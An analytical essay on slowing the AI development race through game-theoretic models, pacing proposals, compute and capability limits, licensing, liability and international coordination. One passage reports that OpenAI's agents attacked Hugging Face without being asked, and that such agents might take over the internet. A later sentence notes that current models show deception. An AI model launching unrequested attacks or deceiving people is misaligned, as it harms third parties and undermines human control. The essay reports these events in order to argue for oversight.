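Even a rough estimate of the defensive share for governments would be a guess. Part of their spending is secret, and much of what they do for AI, such as approving power stations or restricting chip exports, never appears in an AI budget. Governments also have several aims at once. *Who Will Make Money on AI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, lists three national interests in powerful AI: wide use without misuse, systems that behave as intended, and a lead over competitors such as China. A guarantee that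 China would stop racing would mainly weaken the third. The United States would still have reasons to buy AI for its hospitals and its army, and the army might want it even more if no other country could match it.

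## How to slow a race that is driven by hedging

If 10% to 50% of the cloud companies' AI spending is defensive, a perfect guarantee that rivals had stopped would remove only that part. Nobody can give such a guarantee, but companies and governments can make a rival's restraint easier to believe, reduce the loss from coming second, offer protection that costs less than building, or make racing more expensive.

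Which of these is enough depends on the game. In the two-firm example, a firm in the assurance game should hold back if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, so the payoffs have to change.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the second view, as its title shows. But Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes a market-leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause, if other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did so too. A player in an assurance game would say almost exactly that, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma might also say it to get its rivals to slow down. The word "expect" also commits the company to little.

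### Reasons to trust a rival

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies in September to slow down. AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

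Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

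Evaluators could reassure a company that its rivals were keeping to a limit. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them. The objection is decisive in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company would break the limit even if it knew that its rivals were keeping it. In an assurance game, where a company prefers to keep the limit as long as its rivals do, good information might be enough without penalties.

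*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call within a day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so the race poses little threat to it and a slowdown could greatly reduce its sales.

Backing a proposal requires little of a laboratory, but Anthropic has since taken steps that slow its own work. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. This shows that a leading laboratory will slow down a little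 without a promise from its rivals, but six weeks is too short to show what it would do if they began to overtake it.

### What a limit should measure

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. A commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if someone independent decides when safeguards are adequate. But if each company decides for itself, its rivals learn little about when it will stop.

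OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November. He admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

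In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not cover the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Kaplan added that perplexity is easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies to put more effort into the second stage.

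Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown may be even smaller, because companies that could no longer compete on the first stage would spend more on the second.

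AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, proposes limiting how companies use their computing power instead. Companies might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would also have to publish the safety research. This would give them little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because they would pay for the work themselves and have to share the results with competitors.

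This plan lets companies keep earning money from their machines, which makes it easier to accept than a shutdown. It would do little to reduce capital spending, since cloud companies would still want data centres for their customers. It might also gain less time than one would expect. The table uses a formula from Gan's model of a takeoff.

| Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff |
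|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 22 months |
| 10% | 28 months |
| 5% | 33 months |

Cutting research to a tenth less than doubles the time. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a slower laboratory has much more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages. The 10% row may be more realistic for the AI Futures Project's plan, because the group expects the published safety research to advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would.

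Another weakness of a fixed share, according to the AI Futures Project, is that it gains most of its time early in the takeoff, when the danger is lower. In Gan's model, the second half of the progress takes only the last 3 of the 18 months and carries three-quarters of the danger. A different rule would slow the later stages more by allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

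The group would prefer a rule that limits danger directly, once there is time to prepare one. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a month. Companies could go faster when they had good evidence of safety. But assessors' judgements are easier to dispute than a count of chips, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

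The type of limit also affects who will accept it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit on speed tends to preserve the leader's advantage. A limit on capability, like OpenAI's, makes the leader wait while others catch up, so it should appeal more to companies that are behind.

Fast monitoring can also tempt each company to be the last to stop, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Starting the slowdown on a common date, with an inspection that day, would remove much of this temptation. Slowing down in small steps would too, because a company that stopped a step too early would lose little.

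### Making second place less costly

In the example from Tan, no developer deploys at an expected loss once the follower receives 4/9 of the prize, or about 44%. If *I* is the cost of deploying, *p* the chance of a safe system and *D* each developer's loss from a disaster, the share comes from the formula

*S* = (1 − *p*)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*]

In the example, the required share is 40/90, or about 44%. It would fall to a third if the chance of a safe system rose to 95%, and rise to 47% if the disaster were twice as bad. A share fixed by contract could therefore be too high or too low by the time it mattered.

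Tan suggests a *windfall clause*, an agreement made in advance that the winner will share extraordinary profits from AI. A court could probably make a company pay as long as the company was still weaker than the state, but no court could make the United States or China pay, especially if AGI had made one of them militarily dominant. The promise is therefore most credible when AGI is valuable but not overwhelming, which is when second place is already worth something.

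A government could tax the winner more easily than it could get the winner to share the prize with the follower. But if the tax went to the public, it would have to take 89% of the prize to have the same effect in Tan's example. Sharing the prize requires only half that rate, because each dollar that goes from the winner to the follower makes leading less attractive and following more attractive.

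Two developers could also buy shares in each other, so that the loser would not depend on the winner's goodwill. In this model, holdings below one-half reduce the advantage of leading but don't remove it, because shareholders bear part of the cost of deployment as well as receiving part of the prize. If each developer owns 40% of the other and the prize is 50, leading is better than following by 6 instead of 30. The point at which a developer prefers to lead stays at 12.5 for any holding below one-half. The shares might still help a manager who has other reasons to wait, since the developer would give up less by waiting.

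Guaranteed access to a rival's AI could do more to slow the race. Suppose the law required any firm with AI to license it to its rival for a set fee. In the two-firm example, both firms would then have AI as soon as one built it, and each would earn 80 before the fee and the building cost of 30.

| Licence fee | A firm that builds while its rival holds back | A firm that buys a licence after its rival builds | What the firms do |
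|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 55 | Neither builds |
| 40 | 90 | 40 | Each builds only if it expects the other to |
| 55 | 105 | 25 | Both build |

By comparison, each firm gets 100 if both hold back and 50 if both build. If the fee is below 30, holding back is best whatever the rival does, even if the firms were in a prisoner's dilemma before, because the builder is no longer the only firm with AI. A fee between 50 and 60 creates a prisoner's dilemma, even if the firms were in an assurance game before, because the builder can now profit from selling to its rival. A regulator would therefore have to set the fee carefully and also prevent the supplier from keeping its best model for itself.

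A low fee also carries the risk that neither firm builds, which would leave nothing to license and customers without the product. That may be acceptable for a dangerous capability, but it would be a serious loss for an ordinary one.

Gan considers an extreme form of access, in which every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, and each would speed up all the others and bear the full danger of doing so. In the model, they would therefore slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Gan acknowledges that real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the results too. Publication could also help criminals, a danger Gan's model leaves out because it covers only disasters caused by losing control of AI.

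### Buying protection instead of building

Carmakers replaced their robotaxi programmes with partnerships and shares when these became a cheaper form of protection. A government that wanted fewer AI developers could encourage similar deals. Whether the deals would slow the race depends on what the buyer stops doing and what the seller does with the money.

When a company buys new shares in a laboratory, the laboratory can spend the money on chips. If the company buys existing shares from another investor, the laboratory receives nothing directly, although a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. A contract to buy AI services also helps fund the supplier's spending if the customer pays in advance or the supplier can borrow against the order. A contract that gives the customer only a right to buy later at a fixed price provides much less funding.

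Google and Microsoft put money into other laboratories and continued to train their own models, so their investments probably added to the race. Apple, which rents Google's models, has largely stayed out of it. In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two cuts the share of computing power each devotes to capability research from 50% to 11%. A supply contract that led one of three laboratories to stop building its own models could therefore make a large difference, provided its computers did not go to the other two.

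Even then, somebody has to build the product that the others rent. Cheap protection can reduce the number of racers, but it can't remove the last two, who may fear only each other. It also leaves customers with fewer suppliers. A regulator might have to choose between a safer race and a competitive market, and it would be hard to predict how much safer the race would become.

### Making it more expensive to race

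A fine for building can make up for a lack of trust. For the two-firm example, the table shows how sure a firm must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is its own best choice.

| Fine for building | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | Never sure enough |
| 10 | 50% | 80% |
| 20 | 25% | 40% |
| More than 30 | No trust needed | No trust needed |

Small penalties are therefore useful in both games if companies can see what their rivals are doing. A government that doesn't know which game the companies are playing could combine inspections with a moderate fine. Without inspections, it would need a fine large enough to deter a company that was certain its rival was racing.

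Liability for harm is a penalty that depends on the outcome. Tan proposes that a developer deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI. Only the leader could lose this deposit, so the potential loss no longer cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. If the follower gets none of the prize, making the leader wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two developers together requires a deposit of twice each developer's loss from a disaster, or 400 in the example. Sharing the prize reduces the deposit needed.

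| Follower's share of the prize | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 30% | 130 |
| 4/9 | 0 |

In Tan's formula, a developer loses the deposit only if its system proves unsafe, but Tan describes a rule under which the developer loses it for deploying without a safety certificate, whatever happens afterwards. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 80 would have the same effect as one of 400. The certificate rule is therefore much more practical, but it works only if unsafe systems have difficulty getting certified.

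Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so the full rule works only for disasters that society would survive. A smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat, but a developer that expected AGI to give it power over everyone else might willingly forfeit the money.

Ordinary liability has a similar weakness, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms if insurers charged riskier developers more, but a flat premium would just be a tax on deployment. No insurer could cover a disaster that ruined the insurer too.

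Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation to it, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under that law, a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but is not enough alone. It gives companies a reason to be careful about harm they would have to pay for, but much of the danger is harm that nobody could pay for.

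Current American policy relies on voluntary promises. Five AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the Accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much from going faster as before. The audits could still make the race safer. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 54% if they kept racing, and to 4% if they instead agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly.

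A binding law could go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. This could work in a prisoner's dilemma, because the limit would bind every company under American law and the evaluators could detect violations. But passing such a law and putting it into force could take many months, and in Gan's model a takeoff at full speed lasts only 18 months.

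The government could act faster if it wanted to. The AI Futures Project thinks it could require American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. Parekh recalls that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. That shows it can restrict a product quickly, though it is harder to check that a company has stopped internal research than that it has stopped sales.

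In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026) also asks for a law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit that prevents AI from improving itself without restraint, along with broader measures to pace development. A company with Anthropic's lead might welcome such a law because it would burden smaller rivals more. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma should also ask for binding rules if it wants the race to slow, because a promise from its rivals would not be enough.

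### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products to protect their profits, and an agreement to pause AI could look the same. In the two-firm example, the firms earn twice as much profit if both hold back as they would if they raced, while customers lose the better products and lower prices that a race would bring. If the agreement also prevented a disaster, that benefit would not appear in the firms' accounts.

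The Lawfare article argues that legal uncertainty discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Amodei also says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, reject the companies' request for an exemption as a ruse. A broad exemption would indeed be risky, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could easily start discussing prices too.

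*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to organise a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, let a shared auditor trigger the pause, or follow a legal requirement. The paper names competition law as a main obstacle.

Competition law is a greater obstacle when the companies make the agreement themselves. If the law sets the limit, they don't have to agree on anything, and if an outside auditor checks it, they don't have to show one another their plans. A narrow exemption might still help them design tests or warn one another about dangerous behaviour, and it could still forbid them to discuss price, customers and the number of data centres. Competition law is therefore a reason to prefer public rules to private promises,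 but not a strong reason to let the race continue.

### Rivals outside the agreement

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn partly from the outputs of American models and from methods that Americans discovered. If these estimates are right, the United States could slow down for a limited time and speed up again if China came close.

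The group also thinks American companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined government. If China can steal the results, racing may give the United States only a brief lead. A slower pace would leave time to improve security and might even result in a larger lead later. This argument depends on companies using the time that way.

A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might make racing less attractive to China, but China would fear second place just as much and so would have reason to race in secret.

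Amodei wants to negotiate with China and keep the controls on chip exports. The controls make an American pause safer, but they also mean China would have to trust the country that is holding it back. A deal would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to safe models or more chips under inspection. Either concession would weaken the American lead, so it could make the United States more afraid even if it reassured China.

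Hidden progress is a greater problem between countries than between companies. Within a country, auditors and whistleblowers can report a company to a government with the power to punish it, but a foreign government can hide data centres and tamper with monitoring equipment. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends developing devices that show how chips are used, even before there is an agreement.

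A long pause could also make its own collapse more dangerous. If companies kept adding chips for two years without using them for capability research, computing power would grow sixteenfold at Gan's rate. By Gan's formula, a takeoff that would have taken 18 months at full speed would then take about six and a half months. Safety research done during the pause might more than offset this danger, but governments would have much less time to react. An agreement that limits capability research should therefore also limit the chips that companies could suddenly switch to that research.

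### The case against slowing down

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, though he also asks for a slower pace. AI could help cure diseases, so delay could mean more deaths, and it might let authoritarian states get ahead. Altman and Brockman add that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Measures that reduce the number of developers could remove that protection.

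A slower race is not necessarily safer. In Gan's model, danger comes both from using capable systems and from training more capable ones. Slowing down keeps each system in use for more months. If safety research made no progress in the extra months and all the danger came from use, a slower takeoff would be more dangerous.

The benefit of delay depends on how well companies use the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Today's models show deception and other faults worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but they agree on trying moderate limits immediately so that companies and auditors learn how to use stricter ones.

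Returns may also keep the race going after companies stop fearing their rivals. At least half of the cloud companies' AI spending would probably continue even if they were fully reassured, and a company might put some of the money it saved by hedging less into other profitable AI projects.

Reassurance is more promising for slowing only the most dangerous research, because a company can pause that research and still sell its existing models. But customers will reward the first company to end the pause with a better model. If that reward is large enough, a company will want to break the pause even if it doesn't fear its rivals, and only penalties or a rule that removes the profit will stop it.
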